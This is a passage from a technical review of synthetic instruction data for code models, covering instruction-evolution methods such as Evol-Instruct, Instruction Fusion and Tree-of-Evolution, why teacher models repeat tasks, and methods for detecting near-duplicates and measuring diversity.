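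The teacher also changed between rounds 0 and 1. The seed responses in Code Alpaca came from text-davinci-003, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote those in every evolved round. Luo and colleagues don't report replacing the seed responses. The student trained on seeds therefore learned from an older teacher's answers, some of them wrong, and comparing rounds 0 and 1 mixes the effect of harder instructions with that of new responses. The *WizardLM* team had dealt with this problem by having GPT-3.5 answer the Alpaca seeds again. The same control for WizardCoder would have taken about 20,000 calls to the teacher.

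The later experiment by Hui and colleagues shows the same pattern more clearly. They ran three rounds with Llama-3-8B as the student. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote all the evolved responses, and a Qwen model scored the difficulty of the instructions.

| Round | Difficulty, 70B evolver | HumanEval | Difficulty, 8B evolver | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seeds) | 26.0 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 46.8 | 43.9 | 58.9 | 48.2 |
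| 2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 73.4 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 43.3 | 79.2 | 44.5 |

Between rounds 1 and 3, difficulty rose by more than 20 points with both evolvers, while HumanEval scores stayed flat or fell and MBPP scores rose by 1.0 and 3.2 points. The large jump again comes when the evolved data replaces the seeds, and this paper does not mention generating new responses for the seeds either.

New responses are probably not the whole explanation, though. When Code Llama evolved the data for WizardCoder, the responses came from a model fine-tuned on Code Alpaca to imitate text-davinci-003's answers. The 15-billion-parameter student still scored 55.5%, ten points more than with the seeds alone. Part of that gain came from merging several rounds, which gave the student more distinct instances. It is also possible that extra difficulty helps only in small amounts, since HumanEval's problems are fairly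 easy.

Evolution can also make the data more similar to the benchmark. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared 20,000 instances with HumanEval and found that eight-word matches rose from 22 to 80 after evolution. Only four matches were as long as 13 words, so many of the shorter ones may be stock phrases. Luo and colleagues had used GPT-4 to remove matching instances from WizardCoder's data.

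Taken together, these results support one round of evolution with good responses. They give little reason to expect much from a third or fourth.

### Why the topic stays the same

All five of WizardCoder's methods change a given problem, and the teacher is given only that problem, so nothing leads it to turn a database query into a graphics program. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the seed instruction is to write a MongoDB query that selects all documents in the category "clothes". After three rounds, the query also has to filter by brand, price and colour, sort the results and return the first ten, but it still uses only one collection.

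The topic occasionally drifts. Another seed asks for a Java class that stores students and their courses, and by the third round the task has become a library system. But the library system and the second-round student database both add, delete and search records and then print statistics, so most of the programming is the same.

Merging the rounds also preserves the proportions of the seed dataset. If 5% of the seeds concern databases, about 5% of the 78,000 instances will too, with roughly four versions of each task. Rewriting in breadth adds some variety, but *WizardLM* uses it only one time in six, so the chance that a seed goes through four rounds without it is $(5/6)^4$, or 48%. Even when it is used, the new instruction has to stay in the same domain.

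In an extreme case from *Instruction Fusion* (Guo, Yang et al., 2023), a request for a Python function that converts a string to lowercase grew from 14 to 325 tokens in four rounds. It gained eight numbered requirements, including adding 2 to every digit and turning hexadecimal numbers into emoji. The result is harder, but mostly because it adds unrelated rules to the original task. The paper also notes that a new constraint may require knowledge that no simpler example in the dataset teaches.

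### Combining two instructions

Instruction Fusion gives the teacher two randomly chosen instructions and asks for one coherent task that draws on both, with a similar length and difficulty. For example, the teacher might combine the second-largest-number task above with "Read a CSV file of exam results and print each student's average" to write "Read a CSV file of exam results and print each student's second-highest score." Evolving either seed alone would not easily produce this task. With 50,000 seeds there are about 1.25 billion possible pairs, but every topic still has to come from the seeds.

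Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and, because WizardCoder's original dataset wasn't available, an open reproduction of it. They added 50,000 fused instances to 50,000 evolved Python ones and fine-tuned Code Llama Python on the combined set.

| Student | Data | HumanEval | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | evolved | 67.7 | 56.4 |
| 13B | evolved and fused | 73.8 | 61.7 |
| 34B | evolved | 72.0 | 61.9 |
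| 34B | evolved and fused | 75.6 | 62.7 |

Adding the fused data doubled the number of instances. It also doubled the number of updates, since each run made two passes over its data. More evolved instances probably wouldn't have had the same effect on the smaller student, since in a related test a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama scored best with 30,000 instances. But GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the fused responses, which average 712 tokens compared with 442 for the evolved ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of new combinations from the benefit of longer responses by a strong teacher.

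Their evidence for greater diversity is weaker. They represent each instruction as a vector, an *embedding*, so that instructions with similar meanings lie close together. With $d_i$ as the distance from instruction $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $\mu$ as the average of these distances, they compute

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\mu)^2.$$

Adding 20,000 fused instructions to 30,000 evolved ones lowered $U$ from 0.0316 to 0.0226, while adding more evolved instructions raised it to 0.0332. A low $U$ means that the distances between nearest neighbors are similar, which can happen even when the instructions aren't widely spread. If every instruction had an exact copy, all these distances would be 0 and $U$ would be 0, its ideal value.

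Fusing pairs of instructions cost about $2,200 for 100,000 instances, or 2.2 cents each. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 7% of pairs as impossible to combine when both instructions used Python, and about 37% when the two could use different programming languages.

### Letting a model revise the rewriting prompt

People designed WizardCoder's five methods by thinking about what makes programming problems hard. In Auto Evol-Instruct, by Zeng and colleagues, the teacher model does this instead. For each instruction, the teacher lists ways to make it more complex, plans a combination of them, writes the new version and checks it for unreasonable parts.

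A second model then improves the prompt. It reads ten instructions with their successive rewrites, describes what went wrong and proposes changes to the prompt. At each step, the program tests five proposals on 50 other instructions and keeps the one with the fewest failures. It detects failures from the teacher's responses, for example when the teacher answers "please provide" because the rewrite lost necessary information. This search added about 6,000 calls to the 40,000 needed to evolve and answer the Code Alpaca instructions once.

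After one round, a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama student scored 57.9% on HumanEval with the seeds, 61.6% with ordinary Evol-Instruct and 65.9% with the automatic version. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, the scores were 72.0%, 73.2% and 77.4%. Both students solved seven more problems with the automatic version than with ordinary Evol-Instruct. The larger student solved only two more with ordinary Evol-Instruct than with the seeds. The paper lists GPT-4 as the evolving model for code in one place and GPT-3.5 in another, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

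Zeng and colleagues also had a model label the intentions in 100 instructions from each dataset. The number of distinct labels per instruction was 1.95 for Code Alpaca, 2.37 after Evol-Instruct and 3.05 after the automatic method. The total number of labels per instruction also rose, from 4.06 to 5.18, so some of the extra variety comes from instructions that contain more requests. The automatic method's search selects for a low failure rate and doesn't measure whether the dataset covers new topics.

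### Exploring several rewrites

*Tree-of-Evolution* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes variety a criterion for selecting instructions. It starts from 5,000 random code snippets from GitHub. In the first round, the teacher writes up to three different instructions from each snippet. In each of the next two rounds, it writes up to three rewrites of each instruction from the previous round, so one snippet can produce at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 instructions.

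A model rates the difficulty of each candidate from 1 to 10. The program adds a diversity score, based on the candidate's embedding distance to the nearest of the hardest instructions generated from other snippets. A branch continues only if its total is among the highest and at least matches that of the instruction it came from. The teacher also receives the earlier scores and is told to try to improve on them. Finally, the program removes instructions that are too close to others from the same snippet and round, which leaves about 75,000.

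The team compared three methods with the same snippets, the same teacher and the same student, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Instruct (one instruction from a snippet) | 72.0 | 61.9 |
| Evol-Instruct | 77.4 | 64.8 |
| Tree-of-Evolution | 80.5 | 69.8 |

This is better evidence for evolution than WizardCoder's own test, because the same model writes the responses in both cases. Evol-Instruct beats unevolved instructions by nine problems on HumanEval+ and about eleven on MBPP+. The paper doesn't give the size of each dataset, so dataset size may explain some of the difference.

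GPT-4o was the teacher in these runs. Replacing it with the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised the scores to 82.3% and 72.2%, so the method doesn't depend on an expensive closed model. On newer benchmarks, the student trained on GPT-4o's data roughly matched Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model, which was tuned on millions of instances. The student scored 34.4% on LiveCodeBench, against 34.1% for Qwen's model, and 41.4% on the full BigCodeBench, against 41.0%.

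Luo, Li and colleagues also varied how similar two instructions from one snippet could be. As they loosened the similarity limit, the dataset grew from roughly 60,000 to 120,000 instances, and the HumanEval+ score rose from 77.4% to 80.5% and 81.7%, then fell to 76.8%. They suspect that the additional similar instructions caused the drop. MBPP+ showed no such pattern, and its score for the largest dataset was 69.8%, the same as for the 75,000 instances they chose.

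## Why a teacher model produces near-duplicate instructions

Even a teacher with no favorite tasks would repeat some of them by chance. Suppose a prompt can lead to $K$ different tasks, all equally likely. One draw misses a given task with probability $1 - 1/K$, and $N$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1 - 1/K)^N$. The expected number of distinct tasks is therefore

$$D = K\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{N}\right].$$

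With 20,000 draws, $D$ is about 12,640 for $K$ = 20,000 and 18,130 for $K$ = 100,000. So even when the teacher could write five times as many tasks as the builder wants, about 9% of its output is repeats.

In practice, teacher models generate some tasks more often than others. Suppose half the draws are spread evenly over 2,000 common tasks, such as reversing a string or testing for primes, and the other half over 98,000 less common ones. After 20,000 draws, the dataset contains nearly all the common tasks but only about 9,510 of the others. The total is about 11,490 distinct tasks, so over 40% of the draws are repeats.

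| Draws | 20,000 equally likely tasks | 100,000 equally likely tasks | 100,000 tasks, half the draws on 2,000 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 975 | 995 | 941 |
| 20,000 | 12,640 | 18,130 | 11,490 |
| 100,000 | 19,870 | 63,210 | 41,160 |

A small pilot run can hide the problem. In the uneven case, only 6% of the first 1,000 draws are repeats, so someone who inspects only those will expect a much lower repeat rate than 20,000 draws produce. A perfect duplicate filter would remove the repeats, but the teacher would still have to write about 39,800 tasks to supply 20,000 distinct ones.

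### Few seeds and copied examples

With a short seed list, the teacher receives the same examples repeatedly. If Code Alpaca's script chose one of its 1,330 possible sets of three seeds at random for each of 1,250 calls, it probably used about 810 different sets, and in the other 440 or so calls the teacher received the same three examples as in an earlier call.

Teacher models also produce duplicates when prompted without seeds. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a dataset of Python problems for which NVIDIA prompted two models with little more than "Write a function", sometimes adding a difficulty level. The output contained many duplicates. NVIDIA then had a model give each problem a title of five to eight words and used the titles to remove duplicates.

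A teacher also copies the form of its examples, and sometimes their wording. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *BARE*. They gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B three examples and had them write questions about predicting a program's output. The base version repeated phrases from the examples. Its questions had an average *cosine similarity* of about 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the instruction-tuned version. Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts, so a higher average means less variety.

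### Calls with no memory of earlier output

Each call normally starts with no record of the others, so the teacher can't avoid tasks it wrote in other calls. The exact repeats among Code Llama's interview questions are an example. Self-Instruct puts two earlier tasks into each prompt, but as examples to imitate rather than tasks to avoid.

In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) called gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 200 times, clearing the conversation between calls. Each time, they had it write five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science. Of the questions from the last 50 calls, 34% were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50, meaning that the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.85. A teacher drawing at random from only about 600 equally likely questions would produce the same share of near-duplicates.

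The rate depended heavily on the subject. It was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Each figure comes from a single run, but the packaging rate averaged 5.6% over three runs. The paper didn't test code generation. Programming exercises are probably more like exam questions than packaging ideas, because exercises and exam questions both draw on a standard syllabus.

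Dynamic Context Evolution, their remedy, has three parts:

- The teacher estimates how likely another model would be to produce the same idea, and the program discards ideas with an estimate of 10% or more.
- The program stores the embedding of every accepted idea and rejects a new one if its similarity to any stored idea is above 0.85.
- Before each call, the program rewrites the prompt to list recent ideas, overcrowded areas and neglected categories. It also adds one of four rotating directions, such as reversing an assumption that recent ideas share.

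With all three parts, the near-duplicate rate fell to 0% in every subject. This was almost guaranteed, because the similarity filter rejects exactly what the rate counts. The filter's rejection rates are better evidence that the teacher repeats itself less when the prompt shows it what the dataset already contains. With the other two parts in place, switching from a fixed prompt to a rewritten one lowered the rejection rate from 15.5% to 8.1% for exam questions, and from 30.1% to 11.0% for packaging ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5. The whole process cost about $0.50 per 1,000 candidates.

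The teacher's ratings of obviousness did little to identify near-duplicates. Of 1,000 unfiltered ideas, the teacher rated 852 as obvious, and 26 of those (3.1%) were near-duplicates of an earlier idea, compared with 4 of the other 148 (2.7%).

### A preference for common tasks

A base model reproduces the frequencies of its training text, and the web has far more exercises about reversing strings than about parsing satellite data. *Preference tuning* can make this imbalance worse. In this later stage of training, people compare pairs of responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

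Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

leaving out a noise term. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability for the response, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Preference tuning usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The known solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Substituting the reward gives

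$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If several responses are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them. Only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities, and any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1.

A small increase in $\gamma$ can produce many more duplicates. In the uneven example above, each common task is 49 times as likely as each of the others. With $\gamma = 1.5$, it is $49^{1.5} = 343$ times as likely, and the common tasks account for 87.5% of the draws instead of half. The expected number of distinct tasks in 20,000 draws falls from 11,490 to about 4,470.

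The test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of chatbot responses that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish the size of $\gamma$ for a particular teacher, which also depends on $\beta$ and on how close training comes to the theoretical optimum.

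Evidence about the models' actual output is more mixed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave many models 100 open-ended prompts and sampled 50 responses to each. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's responses to one prompt was above 0.8. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of different ideas answering the same prompt also scored above 0.8, with a median of 0.70 to 0.72. The original response pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river.

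*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

For code, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that a preference-tuned model can be the better source of variety. They wrote 108 prompts that specify a function's input but not its purpose. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input and returned something, and two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. The preference-tuned models' valid programs were less varied than those of other models, but there were so many more of them that they included more distinct programs in total than those from base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning. That total is the more useful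 measure for someone building a dataset who runs the code and discards what fails.

Responses can be narrow even when the instructions differ. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) sampled 50 solutions from each of 24 models for 1,000 contest problems and compared the correct ones with human solutions. It measured variety with the Vendi score, which roughly counts the different algorithms in a set, from 1 if all $n$ solutions are the same to $n$ if they are all completely different. The human solutions scored 14.27, and the most varied model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 4.84. The models also tended to choose the approach more popular among people.

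The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because each set of human solutions comes from many programmers and the benchmark was built around problems with contrasting human solutions. It also covers only how models solve given problems, not which problems they invent. Still, it suggests that several responses from the same teacher to one instruction will often use the same algorithm.

### Several rewrites of one parent

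Evol-Instruct creates related instructions by design. After three rounds, each seed task has four versions, which form six related pairs, so 20,000 seeds produce 120,000 pairs. Tree-of-Evolution can derive 39 instructions from one code snippet, and these form 741 pairs before it removes any instructions.

Near-duplicate seeds also multiply. Three rounds of evolution would turn Code Alpaca's two even-or-odd tasks into eight. Some of the eight may differ enough to be useful, but the teacher rewrites each task separately and can add the same requirement to two near-duplicates.

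A chain of rewrites can also return to an earlier version. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times, giving them only the latest version each time. When Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most probable token, it soon alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more versions, and switching between prompts produced more still. Some sentences still recurred word for word when the prompts were switched, and also when two models took turns. Evol-Instruct is less likely to return to an earlier version because it asks for a harder task, not a paraphrase.

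### Using a base model as the generator

If preference tuning narrows the output, a base model can generate the tasks and an instruction-tuned model can then revise them. *BARE* uses this method. The second model must keep each task's theme while fixing errors and unclear wording.

For school mathematics, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote more varied problems than the instruction-tuned version, with an average similarity of 0.31 compared with 0.42. Correcting the base model's problems barely changed their average similarity. A small student model scored 21.8% before training, 22.4% after training on the base model's 1,000 problems, and 29.8% after training on the corrected versions.

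The result for code is harder to interpret. The table gives the accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student on 442 questions that require predicting a program's output. The student scored 18.6% before training.

| Source of the 1,000 training instances | 8B generators | 70B generators |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 20.6% | 26.0% |
| Base model | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Base model, then instruction-tuned model | 28.1% | 25.6% |

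The combination helped with the 8-billion-parameter generators but not with the larger ones, where the differences are smaller than the standard error of about two points. Greater variety doesn't explain the small generators' gain, at least as measured by embeddings, because their combined data had a higher average similarity (0.46) than data from the instruction-tuned model alone (0.42). This was also the task on which the base models copied their examples, so anyone who tries the method for code should check for copying first.

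### What temperature, prompts and several teachers can fix

Raising the temperature changes the wording and can change the task, but it doesn't reliably move the teacher to a neglected topic. On the same code task, Zhu and colleagues tried three temperatures with the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned generator. Between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, the average similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.37, but the student's accuracy fell from 22.9% to 20.1%. The drop in accuracy could be noise, but the results give no sign that the extra variety helped. In *DivAlgo*, three models gained about one point on the Vendi score between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 and another half point between 0.8 and 1.2, while the weaker ones produced fewer correct programs. Some services, such as the one for gpt-5-mini, don't offer the setting.

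Changes to the prompt can do more, though part of the gain may be superficial. Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of getting school mathematics problems from GPT-4o:

| Prompting method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different random examples in each call | 0.463 |
| The same prompt in separate calls | 0.427 |
| Earlier problems shown, with a request for a different one | 0.398 |
| Several problems in one call | 0.347 |
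| A different persona in each call | 0.308 |

Personas gave the lowest similarity, but mostly by changing the story around the calculation. A teacher model writing coding tasks could likewise give a chef and an astronaut the same sorting problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same limit with requests for metaphors. Their most effective rewordings made the embeddings much more varied and reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

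*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for five outputs in one call, each with its probability. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions using different prompting methods, and another model answered them. A Qwen2.5-7B student scored 26.1% after training on questions written one per call, 30.5% with five per call, and 32.7% with five per call and probabilities. Most of the improvement came from asking for several questions together. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities added little or nothing to a plain request for a list of all the answers.

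In *DivAlgo*, the best method was to show a model the solutions it had already written and ask for a different one. On 412 problems with at least 25 correct solutions each from humans and the model, this brought the open model Gemma-4-31B to 70.5% of the human score. A prompt can also name a specific approach. Naming one that a model didn't normally use raised the share of solutions using it from 15.4% to 34.7%, so about two thirds still didn't use it.

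Using several teachers reduces duplication only to the extent that their common tasks differ. Suppose two teachers each write 10,000 tasks under the uneven distribution from the start of this section. If they share the same 2,000 common tasks, the total is again 11,490 distinct tasks. If their common tasks are completely different, the total rises only to about 13,000, because each teacher still repeats its own.

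Jangra and Muresan found that pooling models had a similarly modest benefit for solutions. Pooling solutions from all 24 models gave a Vendi score of 6.69, while Gemma-4-31B alone reached 8.83 when told to avoid its earlier solutions. Adding solutions from two other models that were also prompted for variety raised the score to 9.53, but required three times as much generation.

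## Detecting near-duplicates and measuring diversity

No prompting method prevents all repeats, so a builder still has to search the finished dataset for them. Running the fastest test first makes sense because it leaves fewer instances for the slower tests to process.

### Exact matches after normalization

The builder puts each text into a standard form, computes a *hash* (a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts) and groups instances with the same hash. This takes seconds for 20,000 texts. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes hashing whole files this way. *Code2Doc* (2025), a dataset of documented functions, first removes comments and collapses whitespace, so reformatted copies also match.

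There is no threshold to set, but normalization can go too far. These two Python functions differ only in the indentation of the last line:

```python
def total(xs):            def total(xs):
    s = 0                     s = 0
    for x in xs:              for x in xs:
        s += x                    s += x
    return s                      return s
```

Collapsing whitespace can make different programs identical. For example, a function that adds up a whole list may differ only in indentation from one that returns the list's first number. A safer method is to parse each program and print it back in a standard layout, which removes comments but keeps the structure. The dataset builder can also rename the variables in order of appearance, which would catch Code Alpaca's two even-or-odd functions but not a version that uses a different expression.

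### Overlap of words or tokens

The *Jaccard similarity* of two sets $A$ and $B$ is $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, the share of their combined elements that appear in both. The elements are usually *shingles*, runs of about five consecutive words or tokens.

Computing this for every pair in a large dataset is slow, so *MinHash* estimates it from short signatures. A hash function assigns a number to each shingle, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text. Any shingle in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts have the same minimum only if that shingle is in both. The probability that the minima match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions, the share of matching minima estimates a similarity of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.04.

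*Locality-sensitive hashing* avoids comparing every pair of signatures. It divides each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ values and compares two texts only if all the values in at least one band agree. For similarity $s$, one band agrees with probability $s^r$, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability

$$1-(1-s^r)^b.$$

With $b = 20$ bands of $r = 5$ hashes each, a pair with similarity $s = 0.8$ agrees on any given band with probability 0.328, and on none of the 20 with probability $0.672^{20} = 0.0004$. The table compares these settings with those from three pipelines for pretraining data.

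| Bands × values per band | $s = 0.8$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 5 | 0.9996 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 14 × 8 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 450 × 20 | 0.995 | 0.0004 | under 0.0001 |
| 17 × 15 | 0.46 | 0.0005 | under 0.0001 |

The second row is from *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) and the third from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). The last is from *UltraData-Code* (2026), whose setting reliably finds only pairs with a similarity of about 0.9 or more. The 2021 paper uses $b$ for the values per band, so it helps to check what the letters mean before copying a setting. Swapping the numbers in the first row to get 5 bands of 20 would make a pair with similarity 0.8 a candidate only 6% of the time.

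Candidate pairs still need checking, because many may not be near-duplicates. A dataset of 20,000 instances has about 200 million pairs, and if they all had a similarity of 0.3, the first setting would still select 9.5 million of them as candidates. *Granite Code Models* describes computing the Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair, with a cut-off of 0.7, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses 0.8. On pretraining text, *Zyda* (2024) reports that most matches looked very similar at a cut-off of 0.8, but that at 0.4 they began to include documents in different formats.

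These cut-offs suit files and web pages much better than short instructions. A 16-word instruction has 12 five-word shingles, and changing one word in the middle changes five of them. The two versions then share 7 of 17 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.41. Comparing single words instead gives 15 of 17, or 0.88, but stock openings inflate that score, as they do with ROUGE-L.

Duplicate detection can also miss short responses. Allamanis (2019), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, compared only the names and constants in each file and excluded files with fewer than 20 name tokens. The `price_gap` function from the first section has 11, so this rule would skip it. Allamanis read 200 of the matched pairs, and all were true duplicates. This is good evidence that the method produces few false matches, but it doesn't measure how many duplicates the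 method missed.

The same work suggests that someone building a dataset of 20,000 instances doesn't need locality-sensitive hashing. Comparing 112,000 JavaScript files took five hours on a 16-core machine. A dataset of 20,000 has about one thirty-first as many pairs, so comparing them at that speed would take about ten minutes.

### Grouping the matches

*SEDD* (2025) describes the usual next step, which is to link every matching pair, treat each connected group as one set of near-duplicates and keep one member. This works badly for evolved instructions because each round's version may match the next. The versions from rounds 0 to 3 then fall into one group, even if the first and last have little in common.

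*UltraData-Code* softens the rule by keeping half of each group, rounded up. *Code2Doc* goes through the instances in order and discards one only if it directly matches an instance already kept. This method seems better suited to evolved data, because round 2 could be kept if its only close match, round 1, has been discarded. The result depends on the order, so it makes sense to start with the instances you trust most.

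### Embedding similarity

Embeddings can, in principle, match rewordings that share few words, such as "reverse a string" and "returns text backwards". The builder embeds every instruction and looks at its nearest neighbors by cosine similarity.

The similarity cut-off depends on the embedding model. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew random samples from one pool of chat data and found an average similarity of 0.37 with embeddings from LLaMA-3-8B and 0.77 with embeddings from Qwen-2.5-7B. A similarity of 0.77 is therefore average with Qwen but would suggest closely related texts with LLaMA. For the same reason, the 0.85 cut-off that Lingo and Chhajer used for exam questions shouldn't be copied to another model. A builder has to read pairs at different levels of similarity and see where they stop being the same task.

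Embeddings also produce false matches. "Return the largest number in a list" and "Return the smallest number in a list" probably have very similar embeddings. Yang and colleagues argue that math and code instances can be semantically similar yet contain substantially different information. They also computed each embedding from only the first 256 tokens. With that limit, two evolved instructions that differ only after that point would get identical embeddings.

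To compare responses, a builder can use an embedding model trained on code or compare syntax trees, which represent a program's structure. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) applies both methods to correct solutions. For one model on one set of tasks, the average distance was 0.124 with code embeddings and 0.576 with syntax trees. The scales differ, so each measure needs its own cut-off for near-duplicates.

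### Comparing what programs do

A behavioral test compares responses by running them. The builder groups functions that take the same types of argument, runs each group on the same inputs and records the outputs. Functions with identical lists of outputs count as matches. Hashing the lists avoids comparing them in pairs. Running 20,000 programs on 50 inputs each takes a million short runs. The programs need a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage.

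This comparison depends on the choice of inputs rather than on a threshold. The correct `price_gap` function and the faulty one without `set` return the same output for every list whose two highest prices differ. Random prices between 1 and 1,000,000 will rarely expose the fault, so the inputs should include ties, empty lists and negative numbers.

In *InverseCoder*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a model write a program, describe it, and write a new program from the description. For one model, the new program matched the old one in 76.1% of cases on the ordinary MBPP inputs but in only 69.7% on the larger MBPP+ set, so about one in twelve of the matches on the ordinary inputs was false.

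The test can't easily handle programs that read files, call a web service or draw a window. It also misses matches when one function prints its answer and another returns it. And it treats two different sorting algorithms as the same, although a dataset builder may want the student model to learn both.

### Instructions, responses or both

Comparing only instructions misses reworded tasks and can also flag instances worth keeping. For example, two identical requests to sort a list might have responses that use different algorithms.

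Comparing only responses wrongly flags duplicates when one program answers several instructions, as `second_largest` does in the Evol-Instruct example. Keeping only the easiest instruction there would remove the example in which the program must follow a ban on sorting.

Joining the two texts lets the longer one dominate. If two instances have the same 20-word instruction and completely different 200-word responses, their word-level similarity is 20/420, or about 0.05, assuming no word repeats. It is better to compare them separately and combine the results:

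| Instruction | Response | Likely case | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | repeated instance | keep one |
| matches | differs | two solutions, or one is wrong | test both |
| differs | matches | reworded task, or an added requirement | read the instructions |
| differs | differs | different tasks | keep both |

*InverseCoder*'s appendix shows how much the choice of text can affect a comparison. Wu, Huang and colleagues compared their method, which writes new instructions for code already in the dataset, with Diverse Instruction Tuning, which writes new responses to existing instructions. They found that their new instructions were less similar to the original instructions than the other method's new responses were to the original responses. This doesn't establish that their dataset is more diverse, because it compares instructions with programs, and two programs for the same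 task naturally share many tokens.

They also used MinHash to measure the percentage of duplicates in each combined dataset, as shown in the table. Each dataset had 110,000 original instances plus new ones, and their method added 90,000.

| Method | Cut-off 0.6 | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions (*InverseCoder*) | 7.17 | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| New responses | 8.75 | 3.53 | 1.48 |

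Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.6 multiplies the first rate by 19 and the second by 6, so a duplication rate means little without its cut-off. The appendix doesn't specify which text the rate covers. The 90,000 new instances all reuse existing programs, so if the rate covered only code, at least 45% of the dataset would be redundant.

### Matching pairs and redundant instances

Suppose 10,000 instances consist of 5,000 identical pairs. Allamanis's *duplication factor* is the share of instances that a builder could delete without losing a distinct one. With $|D|$ instances, of which $|X|$ are distinct,

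$$d = \frac{|D|-|X|}{|D|} = \frac{10{,}000-5{,}000}{10{,}000} = 50\%.$$

If every example in a dataset of 10,000 instances appears exactly twice, half of the dataset is redundant and 100% of the instances have a copy. However, only 5,000 of the 49,995,000 possible pairs match, which is 0.01%. If the dataset were ten times as large and every example still appeared twice, the share of matching pairs would fall to 0.001%, while the other two figures would stay the same. A paper could report any of these three measures as "the duplicate ratio".

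This causes a problem in Luo, Long and colleagues' *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well a fine-tuning run will turn out from properties of the dataset and the first 100 updates. The paper defines its duplicate ratio as the share of matching pairs, and reports a ratio of 0.769 for one failed run and a median of 0.387 for successful runs. By that definition, the average instance in the median successful run would be a near-duplicate of 38.7% of the others. I find that very hard to believe of datasets derived from sources such as Alpaca and Dolly.

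The numbers are more likely shares of redundant instances, or values on some other scale. The same case study treats a loss stability of 0.20 as too low, although the paper defines this feature as a variance, where lower is better. It also names MinHash as the detection method in one place and embeddings in another. These inconsistencies make 0.387 unsuitable as a target.

Luo, Long and colleagues repaired the failed run and raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 20.2% to 48.7%. They removed near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but also removed outliers, cut the learning rate to a third and changed two optimizer settings. The original score was below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so repetition was probably not the only reason the run failed. Across more than 1,300 runs, the duplicate ratio was among the strongest negative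 predictors. This correlation comes from general data, and none of the evaluations tested programming.

### Metrics for diversity

Diversity metrics describe the whole dataset. With $d(x_i,x_j)$ as the distance between two embeddings, the average distance to the nearest neighbor and the average distance over all pairs are

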